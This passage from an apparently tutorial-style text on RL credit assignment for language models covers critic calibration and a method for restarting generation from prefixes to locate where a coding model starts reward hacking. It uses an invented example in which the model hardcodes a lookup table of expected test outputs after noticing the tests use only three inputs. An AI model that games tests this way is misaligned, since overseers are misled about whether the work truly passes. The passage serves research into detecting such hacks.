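Here b is the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt. A score above zero means the critic predicts better than b does, but this is a low standard. With eight answers per prompt, a critic that always output the prompt's exact success rate would score about 0.125 at the start of an answer, because b is a noisy estimate of that rate.

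The bands should count tokens from the start of the answer, because grouping by the fraction of the answer completed can make a perfect critic look biased. Suppose half the continuations from token 1,000 succeed and end at token 1,100, while the other half fail and run to token 10,000. The correct value at token 1,000 is 0.5. That token is 91% of the way through the correct answers and 10% of the way through the wrong ones, so the critic would seem far too pessimistic in the later band and far too optimistic in the earlier one.

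All tokens in an answer share one reward, so a band of 5,000 tokens from 50 answers has only 50 independent observations for calculating error bars.

### Restarting around a suspected hack

The fourth check locates the point in an answer where a hack becomes likely. The researcher takes an answer that contains a hack, has the model continue from several prefixes that end before or after the suspected cause, and counts how many continuations from each prefix contain a hack.

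The following numbers are invented. A coding model has written a lookup table of expected outputs, and a researcher samples 100 continuations from each of four prefixes. The example assumes that a hack always passes the tests and a genuine attempt passes 20% of the time.

| Restart point | Hacks in 100 | Standard error | Passes in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare prompt | 4 | 2.0 | 23 |
| After reading the test file | 6 | 2.4 | 25 |
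| After noting that the tests use only three inputs | 58 | 4.9 | 66 |
| After the first line of the lookup table | 97 | 1.7 | 98 |

The standard error of a difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. The measured hacking rate rises by 2 points after the model reads the test file, with a standard error of 3.1 points, which is no evidence of an effect. It rises by 52 points after the remark about the three inputs, with a standard error of 5.5 points, so the remark is the main turning point. Confirming a 2-point effect at two standard errors would take about 950 continuations from each prefix.

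The last column gives the credit for each part of the answer. The remark raises the pass rate by 0.41, so exact credit would reinforce it strongly. A group baseline would give every token in this answer a credit of about 1 − 0.23 = 0.77, including the tokens used only to read the file.

Repeating the test on a later checkpoint shows what training has changed. Suppose the later model hacks in 40 of 100 continuations from the bare prompt, but still in about 58 of 100 from the prefix that ends with the remark. Training has then mainly made the model more likely to have the idea, and has hardly changed how often it hacks afterwards.

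The researcher should remeasure the largest jump with new continuations, because picking the largest of several noisy differences exaggerates its size. A person should read a sample of the continuations, since an automatic hack detector may miss some kinds of hack. Each restart must restore any files the agent has changed. Replay noise should be small compared with a jump of 52 points. In Matteson's experiments, repeated passes disagreed about which tokens to select only when an estimate was very close to the threshold. The computation for his whole study cost less than $10, so the check is affordable for short answers.

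### What to know by heart

A researcher should be able to derive the policy gradient and the baseline theorem from memory. With these two results, it takes only a few lines to work out what objective division by length optimizes and why unmasked tool output is a problem, and library documentation probably won't cover every case like these. A researcher should also remember that a token's advantage in text is the change in value it causes, and how GAE behaves at λ = 0 and λ = 1. These are enough to calculate the toy batch.

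It is usually enough to recognize eligibility traces, reward redistribution, potential-based shaping, hindsight ratios and counterfactual baselines well enough to tell which of them a new method resembles and where it gets its value estimates. A method with an unfamiliar name may turn out to assign credit using a critic's TD error or a fixed weight for each position.

Defaults, clipping ranges and the many ways of standardising rewards change quickly, so they are best looked up for each run. By July 2026, for example, Hugging Face had PPO in the experimental part of TRL.

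ARENA, a course for alignment research engineers, has had students implement PPO with GAE for games and control tasks, then use PPO to fine-tune a small language model. Implementing GAE once is good preparation for the first two checks. Control tasks give little practice with group baselines, averaging over answers of different lengths, or masking tool output, so a course for people who will study language models also needs exercises on those.
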